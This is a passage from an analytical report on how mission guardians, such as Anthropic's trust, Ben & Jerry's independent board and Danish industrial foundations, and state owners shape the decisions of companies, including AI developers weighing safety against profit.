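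The timing fits the theory that founder votes make caution easier. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic had plenty of money, and new shareholders who disliked the delay could not vote out the founders' directors. But the money raised in the listing would have made a six-week wait affordable under almost any form of control. Public criticism and concern about the new model's abilities could also have prompted the delay. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation could lawfully have made the same choice.

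The trust's part in the delay is even harder to judge. Its directors may have pressed for the delay, approved it or simply heard about it. Amodei presented it as the company's own decision, much as OpenAI did with its pauses. The delay therefore tested the managers' self-restraint rather than the trust's power to restrain them. The company may also have given up little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

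Together, the February and November decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders want to be free to pause without being required to. The founders' votes protect that freedom from investors. The trust can limit it only if its appointees are willing to overrule executives they may need to keep, and no public record shows that they have tried.

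## How mission guardians have fared in other companies

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so both are too new to show whether a mission guardian can steer a profitable company for decades. Some companies outside AI have had mission guardians for longer. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a self-appointed board guarded the social mission from 2000 until the company's owner forced out the board's members in the winter of 2025–26. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882.

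### The case against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the ice cream company to warn investors about AI developers. They study companies that raise money from investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They know of only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch and Patagonia also answer to bodies with a purpose beyond profit, but neither has outside investors who could lose out.

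One argument is that mission guardians face fewer constraints than directors elected by investors. Those directors can lose their seats if they waste money, and shares or bonuses give them a reason not to. Guardians who pick their own successors face no such election, and a company can't pay them for good results because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity.

Guardians and investors come into conflict when the mission requires giving up profit. If guardians forgo $2 billion of profit, they lose none of their own money, and the investors who bear the loss can't overrule them. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little for the mission, because the company depends on investors, business partners and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a risk, but add that guardians may also do too much, and may set back their own cause while harming investors. They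 call this combination of harms "double trouble" and count the failed dismissal of Altman as an example.

Fried and Reiter therefore prefer a structure that a large majority of investors can end, and cite Anthropic's failsafe as a model. They expect guardians who fear dismissal to avoid extreme decisions. They doubt that investors would dismiss guardians who were protecting humanity from a real danger, partly because the public would object. But they admit that the threat of dismissal also leaves guardians less able to protect the public.

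That drawback may be larger than they suggest. If a guardian blocks a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 95% chance that the launch would have caused none. Investors could easily mistake justified caution for overreaction, and the guardian could not prove them wrong.

Fried also thinks guardians slow a company down even when they behave well. Managers must win over one more group before they act, which "can throw sand in the gears," he told Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. And if only one or two developers have guardians, rivals can take up projects those guardians forbid. Founders of newer AI companies seem to share some of these doubts. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both lived through the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, founded companies without guardians.

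### How Ben & Jerry's lost its guardians

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through supervoting shares after selling stock to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company.

To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual 11-seat board. Unilever appointed two directors, and the nine independent directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board was responsible for the social mission and brand integrity, and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and picked the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

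For two decades the board and Unilever mostly settled their disputes in private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever to keep open a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive had proposed closing in 2008.

The dispute that ended this peace began on July 19, 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. Zinger could not stop selling only in the West Bank, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. The independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, wanted an announcement that did not mention staying in Israel. But the chief executive appointed by Unilever added a promise to stay "through a different arrangement," and the directors publicly objected that this was not their position.

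At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger, whose license the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he wished. The settlement made him the outright owner of the business there.

The board sued Unilever over the transfer and settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's reasonable consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides then disputed the choice of groups, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first two. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had censored Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza. It later added that Unilever had ousted chief executive David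 Stever for supporting the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, after accusing its trustees of resisting an audit. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's that September, saying it had lost its independence to speak on social issues (Fortune, 2025). Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum responded to the charge of censorship by saying it had discussed only about 2% of the brand's social media posts, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Co-Founder Expects Conflict to Continue Under New Ownership* (2025).

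Magnum ended the standoff by changing Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

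In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit. He held that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments. Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that Cohen called their appointment improper, while a company spokesperson said it followed the merger agreement. By late October the founders were exploring a plan for employees to own the brand. Magnum, which would have to approve the plan, replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

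### Too much power or too little?

There is strong evidence that the directors set back their own cause, but weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and one of the news reports they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but unrelated news could also have affected the price in that time. The pension funds sold close to $1 billion of holdings, but they sold them to other investors, so Unilever did not have to repay that money.

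*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead attributes the directors' failure to the parent company, which could mistreat its mission-driven subsidiary because nothing restrained it. The directors could object to a license, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the chief executive who issued their statement. The directors were hard to remove but had little power, so they could start a fight that they had little chance of winning. Letting investors dismiss them would have ended the fight sooner, but it would not have made them better at protecting the mission.

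Magnum's bylaws also cast doubt on the claim that investors could not discipline these guardians. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the bylaw change was disputed, and that everyone had behaved for more than four years as if the directors answered to nobody. Castel's later ruling weakens this reply, although the challenge to the eligibility rules survives.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the board exceeded its mandate, because the company's articles describe a "nonpartisan" mission and its past priorities were causes such as sustainable farming and charity. If so, the vague mandate was partly to blame. A quick ruling on what the mission covered might have prevented the conflict without giving investors a way to end the arrangement. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes. This doesn't invalidate the argument, but it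 is a reason to check the paper's account against the directors'.

### Foundations that have controlled companies for decades

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that exists mainly to own a controlling stake in a company. The founder typically donates the shares instead of leaving them to heirs, and under Danish law cannot take them back. Such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, according to *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013).

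The directors of these foundations face even less outside discipline than Ben & Jerry's board did. They usually choose their own successors and receive fixed pay with no shares or options. The state can replace them only for gross violations, which do not include running an unprofitable company. If managers perform well only under pressure from owners or for a share of the gains, we would expect poor results.

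Researchers have mostly found that foundation-owned companies perform at least as well as others. Hansmann and Thomsen studied three samples of Danish firms covering most of the years from 1982 to 2008. Foundation-owned companies earned about the same average return on equity as family-owned companies and those with many small shareholders, and their profits and growth varied less. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, later studied 318 listed firms from 2000 to 2020 and found that the foundation-owned firms were more profitable than others of similar size in the same industries, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*.

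Thomsen and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. Their longer survival may partly reflect founders' tendency to donate companies that have already succeeded. Research spending is hard to compare because a drug company such as Novo Nordisk can spend more than dozens of engineering firms combined.

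Low turnover among managers can be a good or a bad sign. In Burkart and colleagues' model, managers who expect little interference search harder for new projects. But secure managers may also make less effort, and some comparisons find that foundation-owned companies grow more slowly than listed, investor-owned ones. Slower growth with similar profits could come from either patience or a lack of ambition.

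The best-known contrary evidence comes from Hershey, the American chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust that funds a school. In 2002 the trust announced a plan to sell its controlling stake, and Hershey's shares jumped by about 25%. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale to protect the local community, the trust abandoned it, and the shares fell. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff concluded that the trust's control was costing shareholders a great deal. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this study covers only one decision at one company.

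### Why distance from managers helps

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations do better than others. In their study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, companies performed better when their foundations had more "managerial distance", meaning an identity more separate from the company's.

An invented example shows why this might happen. At one engineering firm, the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's. They approved a new factory and like the manager who proposed it, so they tend to accept excuses when the factory loses money. At a second firm, a separate foundation board receives the accounts and compares the factory's return with other uses of the money. Its members own no shares, but they judge the factory much as an outside investor would. Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners."

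They found the association robust, but it does not show that distance causes success, since a thriving company may find it easier to support a separate foundation board. They also expect distance to help only within limits. A board that knows nothing about engineering can't tell whether a new factory is bad or just slow to get going. OpenAI's arrangement resembles the first firm's, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

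### Why customers and donors may trust a nonprofit

Another reason to give up a claim on profits is that nonprofit status makes a promise of quality more believable. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer show in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) that even a selfish founder may choose it for this reason.

Suppose a nursery can save $100 per child by cutting care in ways parents can't see, and whoever runs it would give up $60 to avoid the guilt and the risk to their reputation. An owner who can keep the $100 will make the cut. The head of a nonprofit can only spend the money on perks, such as a nicer office. If each dollar of perks is worth 40 cents to the head, the $100 is worth only $40, which is less than $60, so the care stays good. Parents can predict this and will pay more for a nonprofit nursery. Donors have a similar reason to prefer a nonprofit, since an owner could turn their gifts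 into profit.

Customers can't easily inspect the safety of an AI model, just as they can't easily inspect the quality of care. Trustees with no financial stake offer reliable reassurance only if the people who could cut corners also have little to gain from doing so. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic own shares, so even trustworthy trustees don't remove the financial temptation for the people who run the tests.

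### How far the comparison carries

Fried and Reiter argue that the success of industrial foundations should not reassure investors in AI developers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work. It needs the company's profits to pay for most of this, so its aims largely match the investors'. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require the company to give up profit. This distinction is convincing on the whole, although the Hershey case shows that even a trust with a financial purpose can come under pressure to act against investors. The foundations' record is also limited evidence for the public, because a good return on equity does not show that a guardian would stop a profitable product.

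The other evidence on that question is indirect. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. This suggests that they behave somewhat differently, but a company can earn a high rating without ever giving up a product worth billions.

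Industrial foundations also face less pressure from funders. If a foundation owns 60 of a company's 100 shares and its charter requires it to keep at least half, the company can issue only 20 more shares unless the foundation buys some. That may raise enough for a brewery with steady earnings, but it would not pay for a series of ever-larger AI models. Special shares can preserve a guardian's votes however much stock the company sells, but investors can still set conditions before investing, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

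Guardians of AI developers may also have less time to correct a mistake. A foundation that reads the accounts a few times a year can correct a slow decline, and a brewer can recall a bad batch, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Novo Nordisk's products can also do serious harm, but drug regulators must approve them before sale. Its foundation has therefore never had to serve as the last check, a role the guardians of AI developers may have to take on.

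### What keeps a guardian's authority real

The two kinds of guardian differ most in whom they appoint and where their money comes from.

| | Ben & Jerry's independent board | Typical Danish industrial foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever decided after consulting directors | Company board, which the foundation controls |
| Source of money | Largely the parent company | Dividends from its own shares |
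| Removal of guardians | Formally by fellow directors; in practice the owner changed the eligibility rules | By the state, for gross violations |
| Conflict between mission and profit | Sometimes severe | Usually mild |

The power to appoint managers probably matters most. Ben & Jerry's directors could choose one another, but not the person who carried out their decisions. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has stronger appointment rights. After the company lost ground in weight-loss drugs, the foundation disagreed with the chair, Helge Lund, about who should sit on the board. In October 2025 Lund and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over. The dispute was about commercial performance, so it does not show that the foundation would act as firmly when doing so would reduce profit. Sørensen's appointment also made the two boards less separate,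 since he is a former chief executive of the company.

A guardian also needs money and staff that managers can't take away. Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them, and the brand's charity lost its funding in 2025. Dividends protect an industrial foundation from such pressure, but they also give it a reason to want higher profits. An AI guardian could avoid both problems with a fixed endowment that doesn't depend on the company's share price.

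A guardian has more trouble getting the information it needs for a safety mission than for a commercial one. Auditors check a company's profits every year by rules that outsiders understand, so a foundation with few staff can judge the company's managers fairly well. There are no such accounts for safety, so a guardian of safety needs its own technical staff.

Guardians' independence depends partly on who chooses them. Fried and Reiter compare guardians who answer to nobody with guardians whom investors can dismiss. The Carlsberg Foundation differs from both because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its board. A similar body could replace an AI developer's guardians if they became reckless or too close to management, without giving investors that power. Its members would need to know enough about AI to recognize either problem.

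## State ownership and what it does to managers

A government that owns part of a company can pressure its managers in ways a foundation or trust cannot. Besides voting as a shareholder, it may lend the company money, buy its products, write the rules for its industry and prosecute its executives. Governments have owned companies for a long time, so there is far more evidence about state shareholders than about foundations and trusts set up to protect a company's mission. Researchers still disagree about whether and why state ownership makes managers less enterprising.

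### What each kind of holding lets a state decide

A state shareholder is a government, or a fund or company it controls, that owns shares in a firm. Its power depends on how many votes it has and on any special rights it has kept. One such right is a golden share, a small or nominal shareholding that gives a government a veto or another power over specified decisions. A state may also invest through a sovereign fund, a pool of public money that usually seeks a financial return.

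| Holding | Decisions it reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Appoints the whole board and settles every shareholder vote | No other shareholder can object, so only law and politics restrain it |
| Controlling stake | Elects most or all directors and wins most shareholder votes | Directors must also respect the interests of private shareholders |
| Passive minority stake | Votes in proportion to its shares | Cannot choose the board alone |
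| Golden share | Approves or blocks the decisions it names | No say over anything else |
| Sovereign fund's holding | Votes like any investor with the same stake | Fund managers usually care more about returns than about policy |

Suppose the managers of an electricity company want to close an old power station that employs 2,000 people. A ministry that owns the whole company can replace any directors who approve the closure. A ministry with 55% of the votes can do the same, but private shareholders may sue if the directors run the station at a loss to please the ministry. With 10%, the ministry can vote against the directors at the next election and will probably lose. A golden share that covers only takeovers gives the ministry no formal say in the closure. A sovereign fund with 10% might support the closure, since closing the station would make the fund's shares more valuable.

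Governments often add to these rights in other ways. *State Control and Corporate Governance in Transition Economies*, by Grosman, Okhmatovskiy and Wright, describes board seats for serving officials, state loans and, in China, Communist Party committees inside companies. A Chinese government agency also appoints and removes the top executives of state firms and sets their pay. A state may therefore have more real authority over a company it owns 30% of than over one it owns outright but never examines.

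### Control that outlasts a sale

From the 1980s onward, governments around the world sold shares in airlines, oil companies and telephone networks, but many kept control. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, Bortolotti and Faccio studied 141 companies in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Governments had sold shares in all of them on the stock market by the end of 1996. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of these companies by the researchers' measure. The state was the largest owner of 42, with at least 10% of the votes, and relied on golden shares alone in another 46.

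Much of the state's control over companies is indirect, through stakes held by other bodies it controls. In 1996 German public authorities directly held 1.77% of the votes in the airline Lufthansa, but Bortolotti and Faccio found that they controlled 50.7% when such stakes were included. Most of those votes belonged to a state development bank. In Russia, research cited by Grosman and colleagues found that the state had majority control of 14.1% of listed companies through direct holdings, and of 37% when companies it controlled through other firms were included.

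Bortolotti and Faccio define a golden share broadly, including limits on other investors as well as powers for the state, so the 62.4% figure does not mean that governments managed nearly two-thirds of these companies. Of the 104 companies whose prospectuses they could examine, 65 had such provisions, but only 41 of those gave the state special powers. The rest had rules such as a cap on any one investor's votes or a requirement to keep the headquarters in the country. A headquarters requirement gives a minister no say over which projects managers start.

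Golden shares also varied widely between countries. In Britain they usually protected a rule that no investor could hold 15% or more of a company's votes, and let the government speak but not vote at shareholder meetings. The French government could block the sale of certain strategic assets at the oil company Elf Aquitaine, and its representative could veto any board resolution at Thomson-CSF, now the defense company Thales. Some Turkish golden shares involved the government in everyday management. Managers at Thomson-CSF had to consider the government's wishes before proposing almost anything important, while a British manager with no plans to sell the company could largely ignore the golden share.

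### Interference or neglect

The best-known account of what goes wrong when politicians control a firm is a 1994 model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. In the model, politicians want companies to employ more people than they need, because jobs win votes. Politicians and managers bargain over this, and the government pays subsidies to keep the extra workers. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2017) summarizes related work in which politicians also choose managers for political reasons and fill the boards that should supervise them.

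In Russia, companies with government representatives on their boards were more likely to receive state benefits and to provide services in return, according to research that Grosman and colleagues review. But the government may have sought board seats at companies it already dealt with closely, so the directors did not necessarily cause these exchanges.

Shleifer and Vishny were mainly concerned with waste, but the model of initiative by Burkart and colleagues suggests a further harm. Suppose a manager spends a year planning to replace two old factories with one modern one, and a minister cancels the plan before an election. The manager then has less reason to prepare another. When a private owner interferes, the project that goes ahead at least tends to be better for it, but a minister's interference may leave the company with a worse project now and fewer good proposals later.

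Other researchers worry that nobody monitors state firms closely enough. Officials who oversee a company don't keep its profits, and each citizen's share of any gain is tiny. *When does ownership matter?*, a study of Chinese state firms, calls this a "vacancy of an actual owner." Managers may then prefer what economists call the quiet life, avoiding difficult decisions such as closing a factory or entering a new market.

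Jaslowitzer, Megginson and Rapp (2016), in *Disentangling the Effects of State Ownership on Investment*, trace the idea that protected managers choose a quiet life to a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan of US states that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers protected by the new laws closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. State ownership can offer managers similar protection. A golden share that only blocks takeovers might encourage a quiet life, even if the government holding it never interferes.

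Easy credit makes neglect worse. In the 1990s, Chinese state banks usually rescued loss-making state firms because the central government wanted to protect jobs. The government had made no commitment to protect jobs at companies run by townships and villages, so these companies faced tighter budgets and more market pressure, as Grosman and colleagues describe.

Both arguments predict that managers of state firms will start too few new projects, but they recommend opposite remedies. If officials interfere too much, the government should give managers more independence, perhaps by selling some of its shares. If nobody is watching, it should appoint better directors and monitor the managers more closely. The same company can have both problems, since a minister may oppose every layoff but take no interest in research.

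### When state provision protects quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains when a government does better to provide a service itself than to hire a private contractor, despite these problems. Like Hart's coal mine example, the argument starts with a contract that can't cover everything that matters. The person who runs the service can look for ways to cut costs, which may damage quality the contract doesn't mention, or for ways to improve the service.

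Their main application is prisons. In an invented example, a contractor can save $10 million by hiring less experienced guards, which leads to violence that does $15 million of harm. The contract sets the number of guards but not their skill. The contractor keeps the saving and does not pay for the harm, so it hires the less experienced guards. The manager of a public prison would need the government's approval to do the same, and a government that counted the harm would refuse.

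The contractor's independence gives it a stronger incentive than a public manager has to develop new ideas. Suppose a training program for prisoners would be worth $20 million to the government, and designing it would take effort that the designer values at $6 million. The government needs the contractor's agreement to introduce the program, so the contractor can bargain for half the gain, or $10 million, and designs it. A public manager is easier to replace. If a successor could deliver half the benefit, the manager can bargain over only the other $10 million and gets $5 million. That is too little to justify the effort, so the manager doesn't design the program.

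The case for state provision is strongest when cost cutting does serious harm that no contract can rule out and when innovation matters little. It is weaker if dissatisfied customers can easily go elsewhere, or if politicians would fill the service with their supporters.

Some safety work on AI models fits these conditions. A developer that cuts its search for dangerous abilities from twelve weeks to four saves money and may still satisfy a contract that requires "adequate" testing. Customers can't see the difference, and much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. A government laboratory that ran established tests on finished models would have less reason to skip them. The argument doesn't favor state provision of work where innovation matters most, such as inventing new tests or safer training methods. Because models change quickly, even routine testing may soon need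 new ideas.

It also assumes that the government cares about the quality at risk. A government that urgently wanted a model for its armed forces might approve the shorter tests itself. Buying shares is also different from providing the service. If a government bought 10% of an AI developer, as some have proposed in the United States, the company's managers would still gain from cutting costs and would not need the government's permission.

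### Which companies governments come to own

Simple comparisons between state-owned and private companies can be badly misleading, because governments don't choose their companies at random. They may rescue firms in trouble, keep those they consider strategic, and sell the ones that investors want most.

Carney, Child and colleagues followed 238 large listed companies in nine economies from 1997 to 2012 in *The dynamism of partially state-owned enterprises in East Asia* (2021). They counted 228 changes of more than five percentage points in the state's stake, 118 increases and 110 decreases. The Korea Development Bank, for example, bought 17% of Hyundai Corporation in 2003, sold it the next year and bought 22.7% in 2006. Preliminary evidence suggests that states tended to buy into poorly performing companies and sell once performance improved.

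A government might buy a large stake in a company whose return on capital has fallen from 10% to 2%, and two years later the return might be 6%. A researcher who compares the company with healthy private rivals that earn 10% will conclude that state ownership does harm, while one who compares it with its own return before the purchase will conclude that state ownership raised the return by four points. But the company might have recovered to 6% under any owner, in which case both conclusions are wrong.

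### Chinese reforms that gave managers more freedom

Studies of reforms inside state-owned firms avoid part of this problem, because the state owns the firms before and after the reform. In China's early economic reforms, the government let many state firms make their own decisions about output and keep more of their profits. *Autonomy and Incentives in Chinese State Enterprises* (Groves, Hong and colleagues, 1994) found that managers used this freedom to give workers stronger incentives, by paying more in bonuses and hiring more people on fixed-term contracts. Productivity rose with both, and the firms invested more.

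This supports the view that control from above had been suppressing managers' initiative. Managers paid larger bonuses and changed the contracts without a planner having to tell them to. But the government, as owner, gained less than the firms did. Workers' incomes rose, but payments to the state tended not to. Managers' incomes did not rise either, so they may have valued a larger or more successful firm for its own sake, much as the manager does in the models of initiative.

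The main question about selection is which state firms received more autonomy, and when. If officials gave it first to managers who were already doing well, some of the improvement would have happened without the reform. Greater productivity could also have led to larger bonuses, instead of the other way round, since a firm that keeps its profits has more to pay out when it does well.

Managers of China's state firms still faced supervision. Groves, Hong and colleagues (1995), in *China's Evolving Managerial Labor Market*, found that poorly performing firms were more likely to have a new manager chosen by auction. Managers of these firms also had to put down larger security deposits and have their contracts reviewed more often. The reforms tied managers' pay more closely to profit and less closely to sales. Because the weaker firms faced tighter discipline, comparing their later results with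 those of other firms would not show whether the discipline worked.

The government therefore stopped making production decisions and judged managers more strictly by their results, much as General Electric's headquarters did with its mature businesses.

### Moving control closer to the firm

A distant ministry may know too little about a company to control it well, but it can transfer control to a government closer to the company and still keep the managers under state oversight. *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied Chinese state firms whose oversight passed from one level of government to a lower one, such as from a province to a city. The lower government could not refuse the transfer, and it took over the right to appoint managers along with the firm's profits, losses and debts.

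The study covers 17,546 state-owned industrial firms between 1998 and 2007, 1,516 of which were transferred to a lower level of government. A firm was more likely to be transferred if it was farther from the government that oversaw it. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance raised the chance by 1.3 percentage points. Distance mattered more where communication was difficult and in industries where firms' performance varied widely, because general knowledge of such an industry is a poor guide to any one firm.

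The link between distance and decentralization might reflect something else, such as being far from a prosperous city. To check this, Huang and colleagues looked at factories that the government had moved inland in the 1960s and 1970s because it feared war with the United States or the Soviet Union. Those moves were unrelated to the reforms decades later, and the link still held.

Governments gave up control where they knew least, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole would predict. But in strategic industries such as defense, the central government tended to keep control of distant firms too, even though it presumably knew no more about them than about other distant firms. A government that considers AI strategic might likewise hold on to decisions it is poorly equipped to make.

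Better data might not solve the information problem. In *Hayek, Local Information, and the Decentralization of Chinese State-owned Enterprises*, Xu (2018) argues that large datasets still miss much of what people on the spot know, including their own ideas.

Huang and colleagues explain why governments transferred firms to local governments, but they don't show whether the firms then did better. Governments were more likely to transfer smaller and less profitable firms, so a simple comparison afterward would make local control look worse than it was. Other research, reviewed by Grosman and colleagues, found that political ties to local governments could improve a Chinese firm's performance and chances of survival, while ties to the central government did not. But successful firms may also find it easier to form ties with local governments.

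### When the Chinese state took control back

After 2016 the Chinese government told state firms to write a larger role for their Communist Party committees into their charters. Under the new terms, the board and managers had to consult the committee before important decisions, large projects and major spending. The committee also took a formal part in choosing directors and managers, and the same person was supposed to lead both the committee and the board.

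These amendments gave the state more control rights without changing how many shares it owned, a rare combination that is useful to researchers. *When does ownership matter?* follows 760 listed state firms that amended their charters between 2016 and 2020 and compares them with listed firms that did not. After the amendments, the state firms' return on equity rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to the others, a large change when the average firm earned 5.9%. Their productivity rose by 7.3%, and they applied for 13.4% more patents.

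Patents increased at firms that adopted the new terms, which suggests that closer control does not always discourage initiative. Firms can apply for patents on trivial ideas to please officials, but other inventors also cited these firms' patents more often, and investors valued them more highly. The gains were larger in firms that adopted more of the terms. Terms about appointments seemed to matter more than those about consultation, and firms that adopted the new terms became more likely to appoint inventors and people with research experience as directors and managers. They also spent less on executive perks.

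This fits the argument that owners had neglected managers more than they had overruled them. It also suggests that an owner may improve a company more by choosing capable managers than by reviewing their decisions. Appointing a manager who likes research can increase initiative, but vetoing that manager's projects may reduce it.

The comparison has a serious weakness. Most of the listed firms in the study were private, while all the firms that amended their charters were state-owned, and about 80% of them did so in 2017 or 2018. Any other policy that helped state firms in those years could look like an effect of the amendments. The researchers found no sign that state firms had started to pull ahead before the amendments, which rules out a long-standing trend but not a new policy.

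Another test used the dates when central inspectors visited each province, because local firms often amended their charters soon afterward. Local state firms did better after these visits. But the inspectors were also looking for corruption, and that scrutiny could have improved the firms regardless of any charter changes.

Chinese state firms did better when managers gained freedom in the early reforms, and again when the party gained control after 2016. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if a moderate amount of control works best, as in the earlier worked example. Planners who decided a factory's output probably exercised too much control, and owners who rarely looked at a listed company too little. This explanation remains a guess because the studies cover different firms and different kinds of control.

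### Slow investment in European state firms

The quiet-life theory and the theories that compete with it each predict a different pattern of investment. Jaslowitzer and colleagues tested them using 312 listed European companies in which a government owned at least 5% at some time between 1997 and 2013, matching each with a company that had no state owner. They measured a company's opportunities by Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets, which tends to rise when investors expect new projects to pay off.

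| Theory | Total investment | Response to better opportunities | Dependence on the company's own cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers build empires | Higher | Weaker | Stronger |
| Managers prefer a quiet life | Lower and steadier | Weaker | No clear prediction |
| The state limits funding | Lower if the firm needs outside money | No clear prediction | Stronger if the firm needs outside money |
| The state supplies easy money | Higher if the firm needs outside money | No clear prediction | Weaker if the firm needs outside money |

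The results fit a mix of the quiet life and limited funding. At the average state stake of 38%, a company's investment responded 78% less to its opportunities than it would have with no state owner. If better prospects led a private company to invest another $100 million, a similar company with that state stake would add about $22 million. State-owned companies also invested slightly less overall and changed their spending less from year to year.

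This looks like a loss of initiative, but managers may not be entirely to blame. Among companies that depended on outside money, those with more state ownership relied more heavily on their own cash. A government may be unwilling to invest more, yet oppose a sale of new shares that would reduce its stake. A manager may then be unable to pay for an excellent project. That would be a particular problem for AI developers, which depend on outside money.

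Steady investment has benefits too. When European companies cut spending in 2009 after the financial crisis, those with state owners cut less. Workers and suppliers may have welcomed this, even if investors would have preferred deeper cuts.

Differences in which companies governments own could explain part of these results. Governments tend to keep energy, telephone and water companies, which build long-lasting networks and may adjust slowly under any owner. Jaslowitzer and colleagues matched companies by size, broad industry and legal tradition, but a broad industry can contain very different businesses. They also tried to isolate the effect of state ownership by predicting each government's stake from other facts, including whether it had once owned the whole company. The weaker response to opportunities remained. But a company the state once owned outright may still have old equipment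 and cautious habits that slow its investment, whatever the state's current stake.

### State owners and private shareholders

Heugens, Sauerwald and colleagues, in *Does State Ownership Hurt or Help Minority Shareholders?*, found that state ownership helps the other shareholders on average, although they should suffer if politicians take control of companies for their own purposes. The study examined 1,354 purchases of large blocks of shares in 54 countries between 1990 and 2017. Each purchase took the buyer's stake past 20%, which is often enough for control. They measured the value of control to the buyer by how much more it paid than the market price.

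Suppose a buyer pays $13 a share for 30% of a company, and the shares trade at $10 two days after the announcement. The buyer has paid 30% extra on 30% of the company, so control appears to be worth 9% of the company's market value. The buyer probably expects benefits that other shareholders won't get, such as selling the company overpriced supplies from another business. These benefits were about 10% lower when the buyer was a state.

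The difference appeared only in countries with strong laws against self-dealing, in which the people who control a company enrich themselves at its expense. It was smaller where many political groups could block government action, and also where the state was especially good at carrying out its policies. Heugens and colleagues suggest that a capable government finds it easier to use a company for social aims at the other shareholders' expense. Foreign governments did not significantly reduce private benefits. The finding therefore applies mostly to domestic governments in countries with strong self-dealing laws, and gives little reason to trust state owners in general.

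The result also rests on few cases, since states were the buyers in only 67 of the purchases. It held when the researchers matched these with private purchases of companies that had similar size, profits, debt and research spending, but matching can't account for traits that nobody recorded. A government may choose companies with little to exploit or press the seller to accept a low price, and either would make the premium low however the government behaved later. The premium is also weak evidence of managers' initiative, because it measures what the new owner hopes to gain.

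### State owners and the environment

The prison example suggests that a state owner might avoid cost cuts that harm other people. Hsu and colleagues looked for such an effect in the environmental ratings of 4,009 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014. They counted a company as state-owned if a public body controlled more than 25% of its votes. On a scale from 0 to 100, state-owned companies scored about four points higher than others in the same country and year. The gap narrowed and the evidence for it weakened after the researchers controlled for size, profits and other traits.

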